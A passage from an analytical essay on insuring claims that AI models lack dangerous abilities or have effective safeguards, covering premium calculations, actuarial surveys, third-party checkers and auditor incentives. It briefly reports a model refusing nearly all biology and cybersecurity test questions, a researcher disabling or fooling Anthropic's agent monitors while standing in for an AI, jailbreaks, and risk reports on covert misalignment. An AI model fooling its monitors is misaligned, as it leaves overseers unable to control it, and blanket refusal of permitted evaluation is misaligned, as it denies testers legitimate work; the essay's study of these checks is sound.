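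An inability claim doesn't fit the formula as well. Multiplying probability by exposure assumes that twice as much use brings twice as many incidents. That is reasonable for blunders, but if a model lacks an ability, no amount of use will produce the loss. If the model has the ability after all, a single user who discovers it may be enough. An underwriter could instead price the disaster separately:

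> Expected loss = chance that the model has the ability × loss if it does

### Insuring a measured error rate

Insurers already price one kind of claim about what a model can do. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold cover, now called aiSure, that pays when a model makes more errors than expected. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* gives the example of a model that labels credit card transactions as fraudulent or genuine and gets 10 per cent wrong on new data. An insurer can use that figure much as a motor insurer uses an accident rate.

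Suppose, for illustration, that the 10 per cent error rate comes from a test on 2,000 transactions. The model's true error rate could then easily be 0.7 percentage points higher or lower. If the provider guarantees an error rate of no more than 11 per cent, the true rate has roughly a 7 per cent chance of exceeding that limit. If it guarantees 12 per cent, the chance is about one in 700. Emerj reports that Munich Re's choice of threshold depends on estimating this kind of probability distribution well.

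The threshold varies by customer. Mosaic Insurance, which offers up to €15 million of this cover with Munich Re, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold depends on the model and on what the provider has promised. Carrier Management (2022) describes one case in which Munich Re backs TWAICE, a battery analytics company that guarantees its models correctly estimate the health of electric car batteries.

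The test result may stop being a good guide once the model is in use. Casualty Actuarial Society slides (2023) describe two ways this happens. The inputs can change, for example if cardholders start shopping in different places. The relationship between inputs and correct answers can also change, for example if criminals learn to make purchases that look genuine.

Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses. An inability claim usually concerns a rare, very large loss, and if the model has failed at the task in every test, there is no error rate to measure. The method would work better for some safeguards. An insurer could guarantee that a filter misses no more than one in 100 harmful requests from an agreed sample, though someone would have to keep updating the sample as attackers changed their wording.

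An insurer could adapt the idea to claims of inability by paying when an agreed tester gets the model to perform the task, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. The payment might cover the developer's cost of withdrawing the model. The underwriter would still have to estimate how likely the tester was to succeed, but might learn of a mistake from a test instead of a disaster.

### Two developers with the same expected loss

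In this invented example, Developer A claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. The underwriter thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the model has it. If it does, the year's loss will be $500 million, the most the policy would pay. Developer B's model has the ability, but B relies on safeguards. People make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse B's model, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and each success costs $10 million.

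The expected loss is $10 million for both developers, but the possible outcomes are very different. A's insurer will probably pay nothing and has a one in 50 chance of paying $500 million. B's insurer has about a 37 per cent chance of paying nothing and the same chance of paying for one success, and would pay for more than four only about once in 270 years. The standard deviation measures how widely the possible losses spread around the average:

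> A: $500 million × √(0.02 × 0.98) = $70 million
>
> B: $10 million × √(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ $10 million

An insurer that cared only about its average profit would ignore this difference. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, give several reasons why real insurers don't. Bankruptcy is expensive, for example, and managers may be punished heavily for it. Actuaries sometimes add a fraction of the standard deviation to the expected loss, although the actuarial literature offers little guidance on what the fraction should be. At 20 per cent, A pays $24 million ($10 million plus $14 million) and B pays $12 million ($10 million plus $2 million).

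On these assumptions, the inability claim costs twice as much to insure as the safeguard claim. The ranking can change if the assumptions do:

| Assumption | A's premium | B's premium |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $24.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Attempts and use double | $24.0 million | $22.8 million |
| Attempts and use triple | $24.0 million | $33.5 million |
| Stronger tests cut A's 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent | $9.6 million | $12.0 million |
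| B has a 2 per cent chance of a universal jailbreak | $24.0 million | $33.8 million |

More use raises B's premium because it brings more attempts. A's premium doesn't rise, because more use doesn't make its model any more likely to have the ability and the policy limit stops the loss from growing. B's premium exceeds A's once attempts reach about 2.1 times the original number.

Stronger tests lower A's premium, but the loading falls more slowly than the expected loss. Cutting the probability by three quarters cuts the expected loss by the same proportion, from $10 million to $2.5 million, but only halves the loading. A becomes cheaper than B when the probability falls below about 0.7 per cent. Better testing could plausibly achieve that, since raising the detection rate from 80 to 95 per cent in the earlier example lowered the remaining probability to 0.55 per cent.

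The last row assumes that a universal jailbreak would raise the success rate of each attempt from 0.1 to 5 per cent for the whole year. B's insurer would then expect 50 successes and a $500 million loss, the same as if A's claim were false. B's safeguards look cheap to insure only because the attempts succeed or fail independently, and a 0.9 per cent yearly chance of such a jailbreak would make B as expensive to insure as A. An underwriter who prices safeguards from their ordinary failure rate would miss most of the risk from a jailbreak.

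### What vague probabilities add

These calculations treat the probabilities as known, but an underwriter would have only rough estimates. In the standard economic theory of choice, this uncertainty shouldn't affect A's premium. If half the experts put the chance that A's model has the ability at 1 per cent, half at 3 per cent, and the underwriter trusts them equally, the chance of paying $500 million is still 2 per cent.

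Vagueness does raise B's premium slightly, because all 1,000 attempts share the same unknown success rate. If that rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 per cent, B's standard deviation rises from $10 million to about $11.2 million, and its premium rises from $12.0 million to about $12.2 million.

To find out whether actuaries followed this theory, Hogarth and Kunreuther surveyed members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America by post. The 469 actuaries who took part had an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each had to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a one-year warranty for a component that cost $100 to repair.

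Some actuaries read that the experts agreed on the chance of failure. Others received the same figure as their best estimate, but read that the experts disagreed and that they should have no confidence in it. The flaw was either random, so that each computer failed separately, or came from the manufacturing process, so that all the computers would fail if one did. Converted from the study's average ratios, the prices for each dollar of expected loss were roughly:

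| | Computers fail separately | All fail or none do |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | $1.18 | $1.67 |
| Experts disagree | $1.79 | $2.78 |

The manufacturing flaw closely resembles a false inability claim, because either every copy of a model has the ability or none does. The actuaries charged much more to cover it when the experts disagreed, although standard theory implied that they shouldn't. At these rates, A's cover would cost about $28 million. Assuming there is no universal jailbreak, B's would cost between $12 million and $18 million, depending on how much the underwriter trusted the estimates.

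The actuaries also added proportionately more for rarer losses. Six refused to insure, and five of those had read that the experts disagreed and that all the computers would fail together. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Kunreuther found that people's dislike of vague probabilities weakened as losses became more likely. Claims that an AI model cannot do something concern unlikely losses, where this dislike is strongest.

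The extra charge can be much larger than these averages suggest. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports median prices from the same survey. With 100,000 computers, a 1 per cent chance of failure and a flaw that affected all of them, the median actuary offered $82 of cover per dollar of premium when the experts agreed, but $9 when they disagreed. The second price would be fair if the chance of failure were about 11 per cent. Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version of the question, so the exact figures aren't reliable.

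Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters about an underground tank of toxic chemicals with a 1 per cent chance of leaking and causing $1 million of damage. The average premium was about $17,500 when both numbers were certain, $27,000 when the probability was vague, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too. An underwriter judging a claim that an AI model cannot do something would usually be unsure of both the probability and the size of a loss.

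Premiums may also depend on whether experts give the same wide range or contradict each other. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover for fires, floods and hurricanes. Each damaged house would cost the insurer $100,000. Two firms that model disasters either agreed that the probability was 1 per cent, agreed that it lay between 0.5 and 2 per cent, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5 per cent and the other 2 per cent.

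Average one-year premiums were 25 per cent higher when the firms gave the same range than when they gave the same precise figure, and 30 per cent higher when they disagreed. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. In the fire scenario, disagreement made participants doubt the firms. Only 20 per cent agreed that both had done their work very well, compared with 58 per cent when the firms gave the same precise figure.

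The 25 per cent difference is weaker evidence that insurers dislike vagueness than it seems. An insurer who averaged 0.5 and 2 per cent would get 1.25 per cent, which makes the expected loss 25 per cent higher than at a probability of 1 per cent. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this, but they appear to have used an average loss of $1,125 per house instead of the correct $1,250. The median premiums still suggest a real effect, because they were between 50 and 92.5 per cent higher when the probability was vague.

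All these prices were hypothetical. Di Mauro and Maffioletti (2001), in *The Valuation of Insurance under Uncertainty*, ran a laboratory auction designed to reward people for stating what insurance was worth to them, and found a weaker effect. But their subjects acted as consumers, and an insurer has reasons to be more cautious.

An insurer may charge more than the expected loss partly because it must hold enough capital to survive a bad year. In Walker and Dietz's *Ambiguity and insurance* (2012), a cautious insurer holds enough to keep its risk of ruin below a fixed level under every plausible model of the risk. Suppose that level is 1 per cent and an insurer covers only Developer A. One tester puts the chance that A's model has the ability at 0.2 per cent and another puts it at 1.2 per cent. An insurer relying on the average, 0.7 per cent, would need no extra capital. A cautious insurer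 would need about $500 million to cover the loss, because the second estimate is above 1 per cent. If that capital cost 5 per cent a year, it would add about $25 million to an expected loss of only $3.5 million. The capital requirement would rise less abruptly for an insurer with many other policies.

Another reason to raise the price is the winner's curse. If five underwriters read A's test results, the one who finds them most convincing will probably offer the lowest price and win the business. That underwriter is also the most likely to have underestimated the risk.

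The formula from Trout and colleagues has no separate term for vague probabilities, so several people may each add their own allowance for them. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that an underwriter may not realise that an actuary has already raised the premium, and a reinsurer may raise it again. If each adds 25 per cent, the premium nearly doubles. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters state their adjustments openly.

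### How insurers priced nuclear accidents

Nuclear insurers had to price accidents that had almost never happened. In his study of regulation by insurance, Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, inspects each plant and calculates an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. The factor correlates with the safety regulator's reports and with a separate industry index. Trout and colleagues report that premiums differ by up to about 40 per cent as a result.

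The insurers also seem to have judged the overall risk well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected an accident that damaged a reactor's core about once in 400 years of the reactor's operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, a rate 50 times lower. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

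This is encouraging for pricing rare AI disasters, but premiums are an imperfect guide to what insurers believe. If nuclear insurers added as much for vagueness as the actuaries in the warranty survey did, they could have charged as if they expected one accident in 400 years while believing the rate was about one in 1,100. They might then have been right partly because they were cautious, rather than because they understood reactors better than the government's experts. The 40 per cent is also small compared with the fiftyfold disagreement about the basic rate, so getting that rate right mattered far more than grading the plants.

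Engineering inspections, like cyber insurers' scans, are a better template for judging claims about safeguards than claims that an AI model can't do something. An inspector can check equipment and procedures but can't rule out an ability that nobody has found.

### Discount, limit, shorter policy or refusal

An underwriter who partly believes an inability claim can offer a discount or respond in other ways, which we can compare using Developer A. Suppose that before seeing A's tests, the underwriter thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had the ability. The expected loss would be $50 million and the standard deviation $150 million, so the premium would be $80 million. After seeing the tests, the underwriter lowers the estimated chance to 2 per cent, which reduces the premium to $24 million.

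| Underwriter's decision | Premium | Insurer's payment if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Give no credit for the claim | $80 million | $500 million |
| Give a 40 per cent discount | $48 million | $500 million |
| Give full credit | $24 million | $500 million |
| Give full credit, with a $100 million limit | $4.8 million | $100 million |
| Refuse to cover this loss | None | None |

Full credit amounts to a 70 per cent discount, far more than the 25 per cent that cyber insurers offer for excellent security or the 40 per cent difference between nuclear plants. An insurer that kept to those figures would overcharge a developer with strong evidence. But if the tests were worthless and the chance was still 10 per cent, an insurer charging $24 million would collect less than half of its expected loss.

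A discount for safeguards is easier to correct, because the insurer can adjust it as failures occur. Trout and colleagues also favour offering a range of discounts for different safeguards, so that each customer can decide which safeguards are worth the cost. A bank might reasonably pay for strict controls that would be excessive for a business with less at stake.

A lower limit doesn't make A's cover cheaper per dollar. A pays a fifth as much for a fifth of the cover, and bears the other $400 million itself or leaves it to the people harmed. But the limit protects the insurer if it has misjudged the claim. Nuclear insurers also rely on limits. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. The same $100 million limit would hardly affect B in an ordinary year, because losses would exceed it only if people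 got past B's safeguards more than ten times. After a universal jailbreak, the limit would leave B with most of the loss.

A shorter policy helps when a claim is true today but may not stay true. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold during a one-year policy but only about 2.4-fold in six months. With a six-month policy, the insurer can ask for new tests before renewing. A shorter policy helps less if the model had the ability all along, because repeating the same tests would probably miss it again. The developer also risks losing its cover just when new tests show that the cover is needed.

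Insurers often refuse a risk before discussing its price. Actuaries told Hogarth and Kunreuther that an insurer first looks at the largest possible loss and how it would affect the insurer's other risks, and sets a price only if that loss is acceptable. An insurer that could not survive paying $500 million would have to turn A down, or offer a lower limit, however good the tests were.

An insurer may also refuse cover because it lacks information. Only 9 per cent of the reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues contacted returned usable answers, so the researchers interviewed some reinsurers about how they made decisions. The reinsurers said they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, but might charge more. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected that they were missing an important fact or couldn't tell how good their information was. An underwriter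 who has seen only a developer's summary of its own tests has reason to suspect that important facts are missing and can't tell how good the information is.

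## Who can check the claim, and what must they see?

Reinsurers tend to refuse a risk when they suspect they are missing an important fact, so a developer that wants cover for a rare disaster has to let somebody examine its evidence. Few insurers employ people who can test a frontier model, so most underwriters will have to rely on an outside checker. The access the developer grants limits what that checker can learn.

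### What a checker needs

Anyone checking a claim that a model cannot do something must first be able to test it without interference from its safeguards. Outside testers had this problem with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Vals AI, which tests models on practical tasks, reported that Fable refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered in Fable's place on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index. Low scores on such tests might therefore reflect refusals or another model's answers rather than inability.

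The checker needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with its filters off and no other model answering in its place. The checker also needs the tools and computing power an attacker could buy. If the claim covers further training, the checker must be able to train the model too. The developer can run that training on the checker's instructions, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. Finally, the checker needs a record of every test the developer ran.

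Developers have fair reason to be cautious about this access because a powerful model that refuses nothing is worth stealing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce this risk by having checkers work on its own premises.

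For a safeguard claim, the checker needs the system as customers get it, with every filter on, and enough time to attack it. The checker can also use logs to see how often users try to get past the safeguards and whether anyone responds to the alerts. Some safeguards cannot be seen from outside the company. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, which do their hard thinking in readable text, would have great difficulty disabling the monitors.

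A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Developers fix such weaknesses and make other changes to their systems, so a checker has to test them again.

| What the checker gets | What it can show about inability | What it can show about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
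| The public product | That the model has an ability, if it succeeds; a failure proves little | How much effort it takes to get past the version on sale that day |
| Internal reports and interviews with staff | Whether the developer tested sensibly and described the results fairly | Which safeguards exist, and which failures the developer knows about |
| The model with safeguards off | Whether good prompts and tools bring out the ability | What would happen if the safeguards failed |
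| Permission to train the model further | Whether an attacker with a stated budget could add or restore the ability | Whether refusals survive further training by customers |
| Continuing access inside the company | Whether new tools or new versions have made the result out of date | Whether monitors work and staff keep them switched on |

A checker may have one kind of access but lack another. For example, someone who has read every internal report may never have used the model, and an expert tester may not know how the developer chose which results to publish.

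### Gallagher Re's complaint

According to The Royal Gazette, a Gallagher Re executive, Scarratt, told a panel that insurers could study lawsuits to underwrite AI liability, or could "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Gallagher Re's June 2026 report, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, argues that insurers are poorly placed to run such stress tests. Its author, Pocock, the firm's global head of cyber security, describes Claude Mythos Preview as a new category of model, and only vetted partners may use it.

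Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) also argues that standard benchmarks don't predict losses, and lists several gaps. Benchmarks measure performance instead of behaviour, so a model with high scores can still invent facts or make inconsistent decisions. Developers train models on benchmark material, which inflates the scores. Narrow tests push models to become more alike, and nobody measures whether they would fail many customers at once. Fixed guardrails cannot cover the effectively infinite variety of inputs that users can enter. Many scores are also near the maximum. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, gets about 98 per cent on the HumanEval programming test, so the test can no longer separate good risks from bad ones.

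These are mostly complaints about reliability, and some apply differently to claims of inability. For example, if a model fails a test despite having trained on its material, the failure is more convincing. The danger for an inability claim is a score that understates what the model can do. Ceiling effects matter less than floor effects, because a test that every model fails can't show which of them came close.

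Gallagher Re wants tests that use real inputs, include deliberate attacks and continue as models change. According to Global Reinsurance, the tests should measure how often a model invents facts, how consistent its decisions are, how it fails and whether it could fail for many customers at once. Such tests would help an underwriter price the risk of blunders and the effect of some safeguards. None requires a checker to switch the safeguards off, so a developer could pass them all without providing any evidence that the model itself is unable to do something.

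The warning that insurers will price uncertainty instead of risk is more relevant because it concerns access. Pocock told Global Reinsurance that a model nobody can independently evaluate "cannot be meaningfully priced". According to the report, the likely result is higher premiums, narrower cover or both. Pocock also fears that insurers would treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

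Nearly all the actuaries in the warranty survey named a price when experts disagreed, though a much higher one, so "cannot be priced" is too strong. AISI was also able to test Mythos and publish the results, even though access was restricted. The more serious problem is that the developer chooses who gets access, and the insurer may not be able to send its own testers.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

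Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument begins with an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the power to do harm without anyone noticing. The report then argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, so the models wouldn't try to do such harm. Later steps are safeguard claims, that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. The report lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

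In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but they attributed this mainly to limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Reading examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

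Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. It fits the second row of the table above. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

An underwriter could reasonably conclude from this that an informed outsider found the inability part of the argument more convincing than the rest. That would support some credit for the July models and very little for their successors, but no discount for monitoring. It also wouldn't help the hospital's insurer much, because the review concerns models that misbehave on their own initiative, and the hospital mainly worries about a criminal using a model.

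Doubts about the methods limit the credit further. Suppose the underwriter began with a 10 per cent chance that a model had a dangerous ability, and thinks a review of this kind would have noticed it only 30 per cent of the time. After a favourable review, the chance is still about 7.2 per cent:

> (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.072

With tests that catch 80 per cent of such abilities, it would be 2.2 per cent. If a respected checker had little chance of finding a problem, its favourable opinion can be worth much less than its reputation suggests.

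An earlier review shows what a checker's own tests can add. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, among other faults, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that the model was incapable of such work in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The absence of reports is weak evidence, much like a year without insurance claims, but METR's evaluations gave the claim the support that Anthropic's evidence had failed to provide.

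An assessor with deeper access may be unable to publish the evidence behind its conclusions. By October METR had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its broad conclusions freely, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader can't tell whether another expert would have reached the same conclusions.

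METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An insurer should be wary of writing such a threshold into a policy, because if cover had depended on the models staying below this one, the insurer and Anthropic might now be arguing about whether the policy still applied.

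Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence instead and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. An underwriter can sign a confidentiality agreement to read what the public can't, and it can decline to cover a claim until the developer words it precisely. But when the evidence stays private, nobody outside can point out that the underwriter's checker was careless, and Cotra values that outside scrutiny most.

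### What AIUC-1 tests

Companies that use AI agents already have a standard written with insurance in mind, AIUC-1, which was introduced in 2025 by AIUC, the company that sells cover for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An independent auditor examines a company's policies and technical controls. AIUC first accredited Schellman to do this, a firm that also audits ordinary information security. Testers attack the agent with jailbreaks and look for harmful answers, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. A certificate lasts a year, and the company must repeat the technical tests at least every quarter to keep it.

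Quarterly testing suits safeguards much better than the annual questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on.

AIUC-1 doesn't appear to test whether a model is unable to do something. The part on harm to society comes closest, since it covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it calls for guardrails against them. Testers attack the agent as its owner deploys it. If it doesn't produce a working attack on a hospital, they needn't find out whether it refused or was unable to. This is sensible for a firm that rents its model and can't switch off the provider's safeguards, but an underwriter shouldn't treat the certificate as evidence about the underlying model.

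AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Using separate auditors helps, but auditors who want more of this work have reason to stay on good terms with AIUC and the companies they audit. AIUC would also have few customers if few applicants could pass its standard.

### Assurance levels and licences

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes outside audits of the developers themselves but does not conduct them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, they see more private information and rely less on the company's word.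 The highest level would give continuous assurance, even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

An underwriter could use such levels to give more credit for the same test result when the auditor relied less on the developer. The October review of Anthropic's report, which relied on a single company document, would get little credit. Even a high level wouldn't show that the auditors were good at elicitation. They might see everything in the company and still fail to bring out an ability in the model that the company's own staff had also missed.

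CSIS has proposed licensed verifiers. A licence could set a minimum standard of skill, and the risk of losing it would give verifiers a reason not to approve bad claims. Licensing wouldn't settle who selects the verifier or who pays.

For now, frontier developers' arrangements with evaluators are largely voluntary. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an evaluator leaves many terms open, including what the evaluator may see and publish.

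### Who pays the checker?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Donors support METR, which said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Evaluators can also depend on a company in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and that some METR employees are too close socially to the people they review. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that financial auditors face stricter rules.

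These ties don't show that METR softened its findings, and its criticism of Anthropic's evidence suggests that it didn't. But an insurance market can't depend on one organisation's integrity. The best evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own inspector comes from factories in India.

The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Some plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year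 auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

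The experiment changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. An insurer that paid for the check but let the developer choose the checker might get little of the benefit.

The results from Gujarat apply better to claims about safeguards than to claims of inability. A second team can check whether a filter is on or repeat a jailbreak, just as the technicians could measure the same chimney again, but it adds much less to a claim of inability because it may miss the same abilities as the first team. The auditors could also have measured the pollution correctly if they had wanted to, whereas even an honest and well-paid AI tester may not know how to bring out an ability. Finally, there were enough auditors to assign at random, while very few organisations can test a frontier model.

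Insurers could build a substitute for the repeat visits. A developer could give checkers either the real model or a copy with a planted ability, without telling them which. A checker who found the planted ability would earn a bonus, and one who kept missing it would get no more work. This would reward effort and skill without anyone needing to know what the real model can do, but checkers might become good mainly at finding planted abilities.

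### Would an insurer check more honestly?

People who favour regulation by insurance argue that an insurer wants the truth because it pays when a developer's claim is false. The pricing example supports this argument. Before seeing any tests of Developer A's model, the underwriter thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a $500 million loss, so spending $2 million on a serious attempt to find the ability would be well worth it for the insurer. A checker hired by Developer A has no comparable stake in finding it.

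That stake belongs to whoever bears the loss, which may not be the firm that sells the policy. Suppose an agency sells A's cover on behalf of other insurers for a 10 per cent commission. It earns $2.4 million on a $24 million premium whether or not the claim is true, but may earn nothing if a test finds the ability and the sale falls through. An underwriter who relies on an insurer's audit should therefore ask how much of the risk the auditing firm keeps.

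Competition weakens an insurer's incentive to investigate a risk, even when the insurer keeps all of that risk. This seems to have happened when cyber insurers were slow to require multi-factor authentication. The pressure is worse with claims that a model cannot do something, because an underwriter who demands two weeks with an unrestricted model may lose the business this month, while accepting a false claim will probably lead to no loss for years, and the underwriter may have changed jobs by then.

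On balance, insurers have a better reason than developers to want a good checker, because they bear the loss, but that doesn't make an insurer likely to insist on one by itself. Insurers would be in a stronger position together. If those whose customers depend on a model shared the cost of testing it, a $2 million test would cost 100 insurers $20,000 each, and no developer could avoid it by switching to a competing insurer. The group could also choose the checker, as the researchers did in Gujarat. American Nuclear Insurers already inspects plants on behalf of a pool of insurers. Competition law might limit how closely ordinary insurers could cooperate, and a developer could still refuse access and go without cover.

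## How could cover change what a developer tests and discloses?

Before anyone outside checks its model, a developer decides how hard to test it, what to write down and whom to tell. Insurance can change those decisions through moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to be careful if an insurer will pay for a disaster. It can also change them through adverse selection, because a developer with worrying private results has more reason to buy cover.

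### A discount for finding nothing

Before testing, there was a 10 per cent chance that Developer A's model had a dangerous ability. The insurer charges $80 million without an inability claim and $24 million with one. Suppose A can choose between weak tests, which would find the ability 20 per cent of the time if it were there, and strong tests, which would find it 80 per cent of the time. The weak tests therefore have a 98 per cent chance of finding nothing, and the strong tests 92 per cent.

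If the insurer gives the same discount for any clean report, A's premium would average about $25.1 million after weak tests and $28.5 million after strong ones. Strong tests would also cost A more to run.

The incentive reverses if the insurer accounts for the quality of the tests when setting the premium. A clean result from the weak tests still leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the model has the ability, which justifies a premium of about $67 million. A would then save about $39 million on average by choosing the strong tests. So a discount for inability rewards weak testing only when the insurer can't or doesn't distinguish weak tests from strong ones.

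The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts that insured AI companies may run shallower evaluations, test only the obvious attacks and favour controls that are easy to display. It gives no data on AI developers, but the prediction is plausible wherever underwriters reward what is easy to count. Poor testing also has other causes. Trout blames competition for reported cases in which leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model.

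Safeguard claims have the same weakness, because a developer can hire a red team that doesn't try hard. But anyone with an account can attack the released product and show that the red team missed something.

### Changes during the policy

Once a policy starts, the developer keeps the profit from any change to the model, while the insurer bears most of the added risk. Suppose A could earn an extra $5 million by giving its model new tools, which would raise the chance of the dangerous ability from 2 to 4 per cent. The expected loss would rise by $10 million, so A would gain from adding the tools only if it were insured. A could do this without being reckless, since its product team may not know that the policy depends on the model lacking those tools. A developer can also loosen its safeguards during the policy, so the problem affects both kinds of claim.

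Neglect of backup safeguards is mainly a problem with inability claims. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and would halve the damage if the model turned out to have the ability. With a 2 per cent chance of a $500 million loss, the filter saves $5 million a year on average, so an uninsured developer should want it. An insured developer saves nothing unless the insurer lowers the premium. Under the pricing formula used earlier, halving the possible loss would halve A's premium to $12 million, saving far more than the filter costs. An insurer that gives a discount for inability or for safeguards, but not for both, removes that incentive.

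### Results the insurer hasn't seen

Suppose 50 developers apply for the same $500 million cover, each with a clean report, and the average chance that a model has the ability is 2 per cent. The insurer charges each of them $24 million. 45 of the developers know that their models never came close to showing the ability, and their true chance is 1 per cent. The other five saw near misses that they left out of their reports, and their true chance is 11 per cent. The right premium would be about $15 million for each of the 45 and $86 million for each of the five. If the 45 decide that $24 million is too much and drop out, the insurer collects $24 million from each remaining developer but expects to lose $55 million on each.

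Developers also know more than insurers about their safeguards, but outsiders can learn some of this themselves. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were similar in age and capability, but the results varied widely, apparently because of differences in safeguards. An insurer could run a similar test before quoting a price, but it could not discover a near miss that happened inside the developer with the safeguards off.

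A developer may also keep results private because it fears lawsuits. If it writes down a near miss for its insurer, an injured person's lawyer might later use the document to show that the developer knew of the danger. Trout points out that a company can reduce its liability by destroying records of its negligence, which makes no one safer. He adds that liability insurers sometimes find legal manoeuvres cheaper than preventing harm. Research on employment insurance, for example, found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits.

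This fear affects both kinds of claim, and it gives the insurer conflicting interests. Before selling a policy, the insurer wants a full record of the tests, but after a loss, a thin record might reduce what a court orders the developer, and therefore the insurer, to pay. Trout favours clearer and stricter liability. If a developer had to pay for harm whether or not it had been careless, evidence of carelessness would matter less and there would be less reason to hide it.

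### Reasons to take more care

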